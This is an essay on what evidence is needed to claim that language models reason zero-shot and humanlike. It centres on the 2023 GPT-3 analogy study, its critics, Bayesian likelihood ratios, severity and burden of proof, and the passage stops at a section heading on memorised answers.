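# Evidence for zero-shot and humanlike reasoning in language models: what is needed and how strong it must be

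## The GPT-3 analogy study and what its claim means

In AI research, zero-shot reasoning means solving a problem without worked examples to imitate and without training on that kind of problem. Since about 2020, researchers have asked whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do this, and whether what they do resembles human reasoning. Webb, Holyoak and Lu, three psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a widely reported answer in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023). They tested people and GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, on analogy puzzles, and GPT-3 did as well as the people or better on most of the puzzles. They concluded that such models have an "emergent ability" to solve many kinds of analogy problem zero-shot. "Emergent" here means that the ability appeared although nobody had trained the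 model for it.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) posted *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* as a preprint, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published it on 31 July 2023. Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would retire the GPT-3 model used in the study. OpenAI's *Deprecations* list gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date. Researchers who want to check the result must therefore use another model. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used Mixtral-8x7B, whose parameters anyone can download, and confirmed the direction and significance of the effects on the Digit Matrices, one of the main tasks.

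### What the model does

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In training, developers run it over a very large body of text, compare its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives the right tokens higher probabilities. This procedure doesn't single out analogies or any other kind of reasoning. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained the original version on more than 400 billion tokens of mostly web text.

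The study used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that had been trained further. According to the supplement to the preprint, OpenAI first continued next-token training on publicly available computer code, then tuned the model on examples of prompts with suitable responses. Finally, it used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate network learns to predict how people would rate a response, and developers use those predicted ratings to adjust the model.

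A researcher gives a language model a puzzle by writing it out as text that stops where the answer should begin, and takes the model's continuation as its answer. Webb and his colleagues entered each matrix problem up to the opening bracket of the last cell, let GPT-3 continue, and cut the output at the closing bracket. They set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it take the most probable token at each step instead of drawing at random.

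### Analogical reasoning and the four tasks

Analogical reasoning is finding the relations that hold in one situation and applying them to another. In a classic experiment by the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, who also co-wrote the GPT-3 study, people were asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with radiation when a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. Few thought of the intended solution, which is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. More found it after reading about a general who splits his army into small groups and sends them towards a fortress along separate roads, because a whole army on one road would set off mines. The two situations have little in common except the relation between a dispersed force and a single target, which the reader has to carry over from one to the other. Psychologists regard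 tests of this ability as among the best measures of fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems.

GPT-3 was given the radiation problem too. Without the general's story, it suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour, and with the story, it proposed the converging rays. This demonstration used only a handful of prompts, but the comparison with people is based on four larger sets of problems.

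The Digit Matrices were new. Webb designed them with his colleagues as a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test in which the solver works out the missing picture in a three-by-three grid. In the Digit Matrices the cells hold digits. A problem of this kind might look like this:

```
[4 1]  [8 9]  [6 0]
[3 9]  [7 0]  [5 1]
[2 0]  [6 1]  [ ? ]
```

This problem has two rules. The left-hand digit falls by one from each row to the next, so in the last column it is 6, 5, 4. The right-hand digits in every row are 0, 1 and 9 in varying order, and the bottom row lacks a 9, so the answer is 4 9. Other problems used one rule or three, or a logical rule, such as that the middle column contains every digit found in either of the outer columns.

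The study used letter-string analogies, which Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell had introduced earlier to test computer models of analogy-making. For example, if *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, then *i j k l* becomes *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. There were six such changes, including sorting a jumbled string and deleting a repeated letter. The study made the puzzles harder by adding "generalisations", its term for differences between the original and target strings that the solver must account for. With the target *i i j j k k l l*, for instance, the solver must treat each pair as a unit and answer *i i j j k k m m*. Some problems used words in the target instead of letters: if *a b c* becomes *a b d*, then *cold cool warm* becomes *cold cool hot*.

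GPT-3 answered four existing sets of verbal analogy problems, the kind familiar from school tests. For example, vegetable is to cabbage as insect is to which word, beetle or frog? The answer is beetle, because a cabbage is a kind of vegetable and a beetle is a kind of insect.

In the story analogies, the solver reads a short story and decides which of two others matches it better. In one example, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk sees that he lacks feathers for his arrows and gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. In the "far" version of the task, the better match is about a small country whose neighbour attacks it without success. The country sees that the neighbour wants its computers and offers to sell some, and the neighbour promises peace. The wrong option has the same country, computers and attack, but the sale comes first and the neighbour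 attacks anyway, so the solver must attend to what causes what to tell the two apart. In the "near" version, the matching story also has similar characters, an eagle and a sportsman.

### The results

The main comparisons are below. An odds ratio above 1 means GPT-3 did better than people, and one below 1 means it did worse. Brackets show the 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Task | People compared | GPT-3 against people |
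|---|---|---|
| Digit Matrices, writing the answer | 40 UCLA students | odds ratio 1.88 (1.21–2.91) |
| Digit Matrices, choosing from eight answers | the same 40 students | odds ratio 6.27 (3.28–11.99) |
| Letter strings | 57 UCLA students | odds ratio 1.76 (1.34–2.31) |
| Verbal analogies, main set | 57 online workers from an earlier study | as accurate or more accurate |
| Story analogies | 54 UCLA students | odds ratio 0.37 (0.21–0.63) |

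The odds of a correct answer are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of getting it wrong. A ratio of 1.88 means that GPT-3's odds are 1.88 times the students' odds, not that it gives 1.88 times as many correct answers. On problems that students solve half the time, GPT-3 would solve about 65 per cent. On stories that students judge correctly 80 per cent of the time, a ratio of 0.37 would mean that GPT-3 is correct about 60 per cent of the time.

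These comparisons are with the students' average, and the best student solved every matrix problem. GPT-3's lead on letter strings came mainly from the simplest problems, which involved no generalisation. The lead also depended somewhat on presentation. GPT-3 did worse when the researchers left out the opening line "Let's try to complete the pattern:" or phrased the puzzle as an English sentence, though it stayed within the normal range of the students. The very large ratio for multiple choice also needs some care, because the students picked an answer themselves, while the researchers worked out GPT-3's choice from probabilities. They attached each of the eight options to the problem in turn and counted the one to which GPT-3 gave the highest average log probability as its choice.

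GPT-3 had similar but more mixed results on the three other collections of verbal analogies. It matched or beat 20 Yale students on one, and an estimated average for high-school students on another, which used questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. On the last, it scored slightly below 241 students at Wayne State University.

The stories were the clear exception. Fifteen of the 54 students picked the right story every time, while GPT-3 did reliably better than chance only on the near versions. Its successor, GPT-4, did much better in a first trial and was almost perfect on the near versions. GPT-3 also failed a problem from a study of children, which asks how to use a few household objects to move gumballs into a bowl that is out of reach. It could match the parts of a helpful story to the parts of the problem, but most of its plans made no mechanical sense.

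Damian Hodel and Jevin West of the University of Washington published a first reply, *Response* (2023), within a month, and later a fuller one, also titled *Response* (2024). In the second, they make two objections. First, the problems may not have been new to GPT-3, because its training data could have contained them or very similar ones, and nobody outside OpenAI could check. Second, a test made for people may not measure the same thing in a language model, so a score that would show a general ability in a student need not show one in GPT-3. They called zero-shot reasoning an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and supported their case with altered letter strings on which GPT-3 did far worse and students did not. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) have since defended their original conclusion in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large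 language models*.

### Performance and competence

The second objection relies on the distinction between performance and competence, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made standard in the study of the mind. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines both terms so that they apply to machines as well as people. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who knows the material may panic in the exam and perform badly.

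Researchers observe performance and infer competence. This inference is usually safe with people because background knowledge supports it. Someone who solves hard matrix problems in a laboratory has probably not memorised millions of web pages, and psychologists know from long experience what else such a person tends to be good at. Both assumptions need an argument when the subject is a language model. Millière and Rathkopf give addition as an example. A system that looks up sums in a giant table of memorised answers is not competent at addition, however many sums it gets right, because it cannot answer any that are missing from the table. A system that has learned a general procedure is competent, even if no human adds that way.

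The table of results above is a record of performance. "Emergent ability" is a statement about competence.

### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "zero-shot", which the two sides do not use in the same way.

In its narrowest sense, "zero-shot" describes the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They call a test "few-shot" if the prompt includes some solved examples (typically 10 to 100) and "zero-shot" if it includes only an instruction. They note that these terms leave open whether the model learns a task from scratch using the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. By this definition, a model could have seen a thousand letter-string puzzles in training and still solve another one zero-shot.

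The matrix problems easily meet the definition, since GPT-3 received only the problem itself, whereas the students first saw instructions and one easy example. An analogy always contains an instance of its own relation: *a b c d* becoming *a b c e* is part of the question. But the prompt did not include a second, solved problem. The verbal analogies fit the definition less clearly. The researchers kept each problem and GPT-3's chosen answer in the prompt when they moved on to the next, to imitate a person working through a series. From the second problem on, GPT-3 therefore had earlier problems and answers in its prompt, although nobody told it whether those answers were right.

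Webb and his colleagues use "zero-shot" more broadly, to mean "without direct training" on the task. They contrast GPT-3 with earlier neural networks that had learned analogies from purpose-made sets of up to millions of problems. No one has shown that GPT-3 was trained this way. But some training that had nothing to do with analogies seems to have prepared it for two of the four tasks, matrices and letter strings. The supplement to the preprint compares four versions of the model, and the one with extra training on computer code did well on those two tasks but scored near chance on verbal analogies. The researchers think the code probably explains the good scores, because it has the same kind of regular structure in letters and digits.

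The strictest use requires that no such problems occur anywhere in the training data. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, argue that a test on a task is no longer zero-shot if the training data includes examples of that task, whatever the prompt contains. Hodel and West also want the data to be free of variants of the problems.

How well the study meets this standard depends on what counts as "such problems". The case is strongest for the Digit Matrices. Webb and his co-authors made them for the study and knew of no earlier problems in that format, and the university approved the experiments in May 2022, eleven months after the June 2021 cut-off that Li and Flanigan give for the model's training data. The letter strings were new as individual items, but the type of problem was not, and Webb and his co-authors say that GPT-3's training data may have included other examples from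 websites that discuss letter-string problems. The verbal analogies and the stories came from existing collections. The researchers looked for signs that GPT-3 had memorised any of these and found none, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't establish what was in the training data.

One can therefore consistently accept "GPT-3 solved these problems zero-shot" in the sense of Brown and colleagues and reject it in the sense of Hodel and West. The first sense is about an experiment that the researchers controlled, while the second is about a body of text that they had never seen.

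### Three meanings of "humanlike"

"Humanlike" has a similar problem. It can refer to accuracy, to errors or to process.

Accuracy, which the odds ratios compare, is the easiest of these to measure but the least informative about how humanlike a model is. A pocket calculator is more accurate at long division than any college student, but nobody concludes that it thinks like one. A model that beats people by a wide margin, as GPT-3 did on the multiple-choice matrices, is less like them in accuracy than a model that matches their scores.

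Two solvers can each get 70 per cent of problems right and fail on entirely different ones. The model would resemble people more closely if it also tended to fail on the problems people find hard. The 2023 study reports some resemblance of this kind and treats it as important evidence.

A model's process is humanlike if it reaches its answers by steps similar to those people take. For analogies, many cognitive scientists think these steps include representing relations explicitly and then matching up the parts of the two situations. The paper leaves open whether GPT-3 does something similar. It says that training may have forced GPT-3 to develop mechanisms like the human ones, but also that this sort of machine intelligence may be "fundamentally different from the human variety". It does rule out that GPT-3 acquired the ability the way people do, since GPT-3 had read vastly more text than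 any person could. None of the experiments examined the model's internal workings.

### Four claims, from weak to strong

With these distinctions in hand, it is possible to separate four claims that reports of such a study easily run together.

The weakest claim is that GPT-3 solved these items. It requires little more than sound scoring, though scoring involves deciding which answers are right. Mitchell has pointed out that a letter-string puzzle can have more than one defensible answer. Hodel and West repeat this objection but keep the original scoring for comparison. Adding "zero-shot" in the strict sense makes the claim much stronger, because it then also requires evidence about the training data.

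The claim that GPT-3 solves altered items is a prediction. If the model has grasped the relation in a puzzle, other letters, another layout or an unfamiliar alphabet should not matter much, provided the relation stays the same. Whoever makes the claim should say beforehand which changes should not affect the score and which would make the problem harder for anybody. The generalisations in the letter-string set partly tested this, as did the changes of wording, which lowered GPT-3's accuracy somewhat.

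The next claim is that GPT-3 has a general ability. "Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models" makes this claim when it describes "a very general capacity to identify and generalize" relational patterns. This is a claim about competence, and it extends beyond the four tasks to analogies that nobody has tried. If the ability is general, GPT-3's failure on the gumball problem needs another explanation. The paper suggests that GPT-3 probably lacked physical understanding, not the capacity to map one situation onto another. That may well be right, since GPT-3 could list the correspondences. But such explanations need their own evidence, because if every failure can be attributed to some other weakness, no result could count against the ability.

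The strongest claim is that GPT-3 reasons by the same process as people. Anyone who makes this claim must describe the steps people take and find those steps in the model, and test scores are only indirect evidence for that. The claim about general ability does not depend on the claim about process because, as Millière and Rathkopf argue, a robust method that no human uses is still a competence. Evidence of a nonhuman mechanism would therefore refute only the claim about process.

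Hodel and West do not dispute the original scores, but they deny that the scores establish a general ability in the strict zero-shot sense. Based on the results from their altered problems, they also reject the idea that GPT-3 developed mechanisms like those of human intelligence. Webb and his colleagues had raised that idea only as one possibility among others.

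## How strong the evidence must be and who has to supply it

Hodel and West's demand for extraordinary evidence comes from a much older argument about miracles. People have meant different things by "extraordinary", and how much evidence Webb and his colleagues had to provide depends partly on which meaning is right.

### From miracles to the Sagan standard

In *Of Miracles* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked when a report of a miracle deserves belief. He argued that a wise person "proportions his belief to the evidence". A hundred observations on one side and fifty on the other leave the matter doubtful, while a hundred against one give fairly strong assurance. Testimony counts as evidence because experience shows that witnesses usually tell the truth. But if a witness reports a piece of lead hanging unsupported in the air, experience also counts against the report. Hume would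 believe such a report only if its falsehood would be a greater miracle than the event itself. If someone said that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more probable that the man had revived or that the speaker was lying or mistaken.

The modern slogan, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", comes from the 1970s, when a movement of sceptics began to investigate claims of the paranormal. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi wrote in 1975 that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary "proof". According to Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012), he described such claims as "revolutionary in their implications for established scientific generalizations" and linked the idea to Hume. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the version with "evidence" famous in *Broca's Brain* (1979), and many people now call it the Sagan standard. A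 message to a linguists' mailing list, *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, traces Sagan's wording to the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977 and notes that Truzzi claimed to have coined the phrase.

Sagan did not define "extraordinary", but he was writing about levitation, visits by alien spacecraft and razor blades that supposedly stay sharp inside pyramids. He thought scientists should investigate such claims and that the burden of proof lay with the people making them.

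Hodel and West write that anyone who claims zero-shot reasoning must, at the very least, show that the problems and their variations were absent from the training data. They admit that confirming this would be "nearly impossible" even for researchers with access to the data, but they argue that this difficulty doesn't justify making the claim without proof.

### Whether zero-shot reasoning is extraordinary

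The geologist David Deming (2016) argues in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that the missing definition has let people use the slogan against any idea they dislike. One of his examples is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid set off a sudden cooling 12,900 years ago. Its supporters had found glass, carbon spherules and unusual amounts of iridium in sediments of the right age, but two critics still dismissed it as an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence.

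Deming would call a claim extraordinary only if a massive body of evidence directly contradicts it. Being new or disagreeing with the experts is not enough. The claim that a rock hovers in the air would be extraordinary, because people have seen countless rocks fall. The claim that a heavier-than-air machine could fly would not have been, even before anyone built one, because rocks have no wings or engines and their fall is no evidence about aeroplanes.

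By this definition, zero-shot reasoning was not extraordinary in 2023. Earlier neural networks had needed direct training on analogies, but they were different systems, and Deming would treat them as he treats the rocks. Hodel and West also cite many findings that small changes to a task can make language models fail. Those findings count against a robust general ability, but they are not a long, uniform record of models like GPT-3 failing at problems like these.

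Deming's definition is too strict, though, and he is wrong to find it in Hume. Hume thinks an Indian prince who had never seen ice "reasoned justly" when he refused to believe in frost. In a note, Hume adds that freezing did not contradict the prince's experience, since he had never been in a cold country in winter. Hume still calls freezing "extraordinary" and says it needs "pretty strong testimony", because it doesn't fit the analogy with other effects of cold, which are usually gradual, whereas water turns solid all at once. Hume therefore allows for degrees of strangeness, with miracles as the extreme case.

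The case of GPT-3 in 2023 resembles that of the frost. Earlier networks were similar enough to GPT-3 to suggest that it would need training on a task before it could do it, but different enough that this expectation could easily be wrong. Some extra evidence was therefore needed, but far less than for a hovering rock. Deming would not require even this much. He writes of cold fusion that if an experimenter changes a single parameter, all the earlier failures cease to count, and one success makes the score "one-to-zero" in favour. Under that rule, researchers would have to discard everything they had learned from one language model as soon as a company released the next.

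Hodel and West object that a model with memorised answers would have produced the same scores, so nobody can tell from the scores whether GPT-3 reasoned. Their objection has little to do with how surprising GPT-3's success was, and it would be a fair criticism of the test even if everyone had expected that success.

The general claim that a language model can solve an unfamiliar kind of problem is much less surprising in late 2026 than it was in 2023, since AI systems have now solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Anyone who thought in 2023 that the claim was almost certainly false should reconsider. But these successes are mostly evidence about current models. GPT-3 was an older model with different training, so they are only weak evidence about what it did with letter strings in 2022, and even weaker evidence that any model reasons by the same process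 as people.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a probability, turns the Sagan standard into arithmetic. In its odds form it is:

```
posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio
```

A claim's prior odds are the odds someone gives it before seeing the evidence, and its posterior odds are the odds they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

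Take a sceptic who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a certain model can solve new analogy problems zero-shot. Her prior odds are 1 to 99. To reach even odds she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99. To reach 95 per cent, which is odds of 19 to 1, she needs 19 × 99, or 1,881. A colleague who starts with a more generous prior needs much less:

| Prior probability | Likelihood ratio needed for even odds | Likelihood ratio needed for 95 per cent |
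|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 99 | 1,881 |
| 10 per cent | 9 | 171 |
| 50 per cent | 1 | 19 |

The priors here are only illustrations, since nobody has measured how probable zero-shot reasoning was in 2023. But the table shows that "extraordinary evidence" can be defined as evidence with a high likelihood ratio. Deming is right that science does not have separate types of evidence for ordinary and strange claims.

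A high ratio depends mostly on how likely the result would have been if the claim were false. The numerator is a probability, so it can't be more than 1. For the ratio to reach 1,881, the denominator must therefore be no more than 1 in 1,881, so a model without the ability must have had almost no chance of producing the same result. Even a perfect score, which makes the numerator as favourable as it can be, may be poor evidence if a model without the ability could easily have got it too.

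### Why more test items cannot replace controls

A confound is something other than the ability under test that could produce the same result. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model without the ability was trained on the test problems or close variants of them, and that this training would let it answer every problem correctly. A perfect score would then have at least a 10 per cent chance of occurring without the ability, so its likelihood ratio could be at most 1 divided by 0.10, which is 10. The sceptic who began at odds of 1 to 99 could reach at most 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent.

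Adding problems to the test does not help. Imagine matrix problems with eight possible answers each, and a model that gets all of them right. If guessing were the only alternative to real ability, each correct answer would multiply the likelihood ratio by eight. With the confound in play, the ratio for *n* problems is 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/8)ⁿ), and it soon stops rising:

| Problems, all answered correctly | Ratio if guessing is the only alternative | Ratio with a 10 per cent chance of the confound |
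|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 64 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 9.98 |
| 10 | about 1.07 billion | just under 10 |

After four problems, luck is no longer a serious explanation, and another thousand problems from the same source would add almost nothing. A control would help more. This is a change to the study that makes the confound less likely or shows whether it was present. If using new problems or searching the training data reduced the chance of the confound from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the results could raise the odds of the claim by a factor of up to 1,000, instead of 10. A sceptic who starts out giving the claim a 1 per cent probability would need the chance of the confound to be at most about 1 in 1,900 to reach 95 per cent.

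Controls also matter to people who don't find the claim strange. Someone who starts at even odds and updates by the maximum factor of 10 ends up at about 91 per cent, still short of 95. General progress in AI may justify a higher prior, but it does not fix a test that a model could pass with memorised answers.

A second kind of task can raise the maximum likelihood ratio if its confound is independent of the first task's. If matrices and letter strings each had an independent 10 per cent chance of contamination, success on both could give a ratio of up to 100. The confounds for the four tasks in the GPT-3 study are not fully independent, because the same model, with the same training data, answered all four.

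Repetition is valuable in science when it changes whatever might have gone wrong the first time, which fifty more letter strings in the same format don't do. Deming's account of extraordinary evidence fails because he takes such evidence to be simply a very large number of observations. He writes that if people have watched lead fall a million times, a million and one observations of floating lead would be needed to establish that it floats. That count would settle the matter if every observation had its own separate chance of being wrong, but if a million and one people all watched the same conjuror, their number would matter very little. Hume considered the number of witnesses, but he also asked whether they contradicted each other, what their characters were like and whether they had an interest in the story.

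### Severity

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo reaches a similar conclusion without using prior probabilities. Under her severity requirement, a result supports a claim only if it agrees with the claim and the test would probably have given a different result if the claim were false. A patient who reads the bottom line of an eye chart has shown good eyesight, unless he had memorized the chart. In that case the test was not severe, because he would have passed even with bad eyesight.

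Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, recall Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems in the early 1900s until it emerged that his owner was unconsciously giving him cues. His correct answers, however many there were, were not a severe test of arithmetic, because a horse that could read the cues would have passed as easily as one that could add. Hans failed when people asked him questions whose answers they did not know, although a horse that could calculate would still have succeeded.

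A test is severe only relative to a particular way of being wrong. The multiple-choice matrices tested GPT-3 severely for guessing, since a guesser would get only about one in eight right. Because the matrices were new problems, they also tested it fairly severely for memorised answers. The letter strings did this less well because they are a known type of puzzle. To compensate, Webb and his colleagues asked GPT-3 about the letter-string problems to see whether it knew them. Hodel and West call the result weak evidence, because such a question has many possible answers and the ones GPT-3 gave were ambiguous. The evidence is also weak by Mayo's requirement, because a model could easily have trained on such puzzles and still reply vaguely when asked about them. The check might well have turned out the same whether or not GPT-3 had seen them.

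The requirement applies to failures too. A low score supports the claim that a model lacks an ability only if a model with the ability would probably have scored higher.

Because severity does not involve a prior, people who disagree about how improbable zero-shot reasoning is can still agree on whether a test was any good. But we cannot use severity alone to decide how far to believe a claim that has passed. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, discuss a case in which the prior clearly matters. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show people responding to events that had not happened yet. Few suspected fraud, but the hypothesis was so improbable that, in Pigliucci and Boudry's view, the burden of proof stayed with the believers until someone could replicate the results, and the researchers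 who tried could not.

### Who carries the burden of proof

The burden of proof determines which view should stand if the evidence does not settle the matter. The philosophers Pigliucci and Boudry distinguish two kinds. The evidential burden falls on the side whose position is less probable given what is already known. The prudential burden also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Makers of smoke alarms accept many false alarms because a missed fire is much worse. Criminal courts, by contrast, presume innocence because they regard convicting an innocent person as worse than letting a guilty one go.

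Assigning the evidential burden requires an agreed prior. A believer in flying saucers may sincerely think that any unexplained light in the sky is probably a spaceship, and on that prior the doubters have to prove their case. Pigliucci and Boudry propose taking the prior from the consensus of the relevant experts. They suggest that if the experts have no settled view, the burden arguably rests on whoever makes a new or interesting claim.

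The GPT-3 dispute fits this second case. Experts disagreed in 2023 about what language models could do, so the burden of proof was on Webb and his colleagues because they were making the new claim. This would have been true even if the claim had not been extraordinary.

The burden of proof can also shift as evidence accumulates. Pigliucci and Boudry describe how climate scientists once had to show that human activity was warming the planet, whereas now the doubters have to make their case. Similarly, anyone who claims in 2026 that no language model can solve an unfamiliar problem has to explain a good deal of evidence to the contrary. But someone who claims that a particular model solved a particular test zero-shot still has to show it, because the general trend does not establish what that model had been exposed to.

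Pigliucci and Boudry also warn sceptics against demanding evidence that nobody could supply. Hodel and West's demand, which they call nearly impossible to meet, comes close to this. Their point that difficulty is no excuse is fair, since a researcher who can't support a claim should make a weaker one. But the arithmetic above allows a more reasonable demand. Researchers have to show that the data is unlikely enough to have contained anything similar, rather than prove that it didn't. How unlikely this must be depends on the prior and on the confidence they want to express.

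A prudential burden of proof depends on which mistake would do more harm, so two groups with the same test score can need proof of opposite claims, even if they agree on how probable the ability is. A hospital that wants to use a model on unusual cases has more to lose from wrongly believing that the model can reason about them, so it should ask for proof that the model can. A safety team deciding whether a model could devise a new kind of cyberattack has more to lose from wrongly believing that it couldn't, so the team should ask for proof that the model couldn't.

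### Morgan's Canon

C. Lloyd Morgan, a founder of animal psychology, held that one should not explain an animal's action by a higher psychological process if a lower one explains it fairly. A dog that lifts a latch and opens a gate may understand how latches work, or it may have pushed at the gate until something happened and then repeated the movement that worked. This long-standing rule, called Morgan's Canon, protects against anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human characteristics to other things on weak evidence.

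The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Morgan’s Canon, Meet Hume’s Dictum*, distinguishes a strong and a weak reading of the rule. Many psychologists adopt the strong reading, on which the lower process is the default until somebody shows that only the higher one can explain the result. On the weak reading, which Buckner adopts, a researcher should withhold judgement when both would explain the result. Curry, in *Morgan’s Quaker gun and the species of belief*, argues that people have often misread Morgan as condemning mentalistic explanations whenever a simpler account of the behaviour is available.

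On the strong reading, GPT-3's letter-string scores would count as memorisation until someone proved otherwise, while on the weak reading, whether they came from memorisation would be an open question. Hodel and West need only the weak reading for their main argument, that the study's methods could not establish zero-shot reasoning.

The strong reading is also hard to justify for a language model, because Morgan's "lower" and "higher" refer to a scale of evolution and development on which language models have no place. Memorisation is not obviously the simpler explanation either, since in a student it would be more astonishing than reasoning. But researchers have repeatedly got language models to reproduce passages of their training data word for word, so memorisation is a rival explanation worth testing for, though not the default.

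### An inflated picture of people

Buckner mainly criticizes a bias that the Canon does not prevent. He calls it anthropofabulation, from "anthropocentrism" and "confabulation". It means defining an ability by its human version while exaggerating how well people perform it.

His chief example is theory of mind, the ability to understand what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees respond sensibly to what a rival can see when they compete, but they mostly fail at tasks that require cooperation. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and other sceptics deny that this is theory of mind, because they reserve the term for an abstract grasp of mental states that works across very different situations. But Povinelli has conceded that people don't rely on that ability in most everyday dealings with each other, so the sceptics have held chimpanzees to a standard that people seldom meet.

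Buckner's remedy also comes from Hume, who wrote in 1739 that an explanation of any mental operation common to people and animals must apply to both. Buckner takes this to mean that researchers should raise the same doubts about a person's performance as they do about an animal's.

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, extends the argument to neural networks. Critics had objected that these networks need enormous numbers of examples, while a person can learn a new handwritten character from just one. Buckner replies that the person has already spent years reading and writing other characters. He also thinks people undercount the examples they learn from. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles and may replay the memory in sleep, which together might add up to tens of thousands of examples. He also warns that critics can respond to every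 success by narrowing their definition of "real" or "genuine" ability. The article leaves out language models, although Buckner thought the same biases appear in judgements of them.

Under the strictest definition of "zero-shot", GPT-3 is disqualified if its training data contained a variation of a test problem. By the same standard, the UCLA students probably did not reason zero-shot either. Nobody checked whether they had seen variations of the test problems before, but they had known the alphabet since early childhood, and many must have met "what comes next?" puzzles at school or in magazines.

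Hodel and West could answer that a student has seen a few such puzzles and forgotten most of them, while GPT-3 was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. That is a good answer, but it concerns how probable memorisation is, not how to define zero-shot reasoning. The definition should be the same for people and models. A model can still be much more likely than a person to have merely recalled the answer, and so need stricter controls.

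### "It was memorised" is also a claim

People who defend a model's result may argue that saying the model memorised its answers is a positive claim, so the critics should prove it.

Whether a claim is worded positively or negatively does not determine who has to prove it. Pigliucci and Boudry point out that simple logic turns any positive claim into a negative one and back again. They also give a case in which the burden plainly lies with the people who deny something. Historians no longer have to prove that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in their camps, and anyone who denies it has to supply the evidence.

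The evidence a critic needs depends on the claim. Readers can check the study's methods to see whether the experiment ruled out memorisation, but a critic who says that GPT-3 memorised the answers is making a claim about the model and needs evidence for it, as anyone making such a claim would.

Even the weaker statement needs a reason to take the possibility of memorisation seriously. If the chance of memorisation were 1 in 100,000, it would limit the likelihood ratio to 100,000, which is too high a limit to matter. Pigliucci and Boudry use a distinction from legal theory between the global burden of proof, which stays with the side that wants to establish the main claim, and local burdens, which arise over particular points in the argument. Webb and his colleagues have the global burden of showing that GPT-3 has the ability, while their critics have a local burden of showing that memorisation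 is a credible explanation for the task in question.

Hodel and West have supplied strong enough evidence for the letter strings but not for the Digit Matrices. The matrix problems were new, although Hodel and West write that the original paper offers no evidence of novelty for any of the four tasks. GPT-3's training data may well have included text about matrix tests in general, but that is a much weaker confound than having included the answers.

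In their appendix, Hodel and West also make the stronger claim, suggesting that the reason GPT-3 succeeds with the ordinary alphabet and fails with an altered one "resides in the training data". One piece of evidence is that ChatGPT could produce examples of letter-string problems when asked, which they call circumstantial because ChatGPT had trained on more data than GPT-3. The other is that GPT-3 scored lower on the altered problems. Memorisation would cause such a drop, but so would any extra difficulty that the alteration introduced and GPT-3 couldn't handle. To support the stronger claim, they would have to separate those two explanations, just as they ask Webb and his colleagues to separate reasoning from recall.

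### Strong evidence can be cheap

This standard may be easier to meet than it sounds, because large likelihood ratios are common in everyday life. Mark Xu gives his own name as an example in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Before he introduces himself, the odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are perhaps 1 to 1,000,000. Afterwards, most people would bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence has that name on it. His introduction therefore provides a likelihood ratio of 20 million. Xu concludes that extraordinary claims do require extraordinary evidence, but that such evidence may be more common than people think.

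One reader replied that the same trick would not work for Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. The name may be no less probable, but a stranger's word is weaker evidence for it because the stranger could easily be joking. Another commenter, Marcello Herreshoff, described a ceiling like the one above. If one person in a thousand were an identity thief with a perfect forged licence, no inspection of licences could make anyone more than 99.9 per cent sure of a person's name. A third, Satvik Beri, warned that people become overconfident when they add up many small pieces of evidence and ignore the correlations between them. Counting fifty letter strings from one source as fifty separate pieces of evidence is an example of this mistake.

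For language models, some of the evidence is easy to get. A solver who writes down four letters at random has one chance in 456,976 of producing *i j k m*, so a single correct answer all but rules out luck. It is nearly as easy to rule out that the model has seen the exact problem before. The alphabet can be arranged in about 4 × 10²⁶ orders, so a researcher who shuffles it by computer can be confident that no website has ever printed a puzzle in that order. It is harder to show that the model did not learn a narrow trick from similar puzzles that happens to work on the new problem too.

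## Ruling out memorised answers

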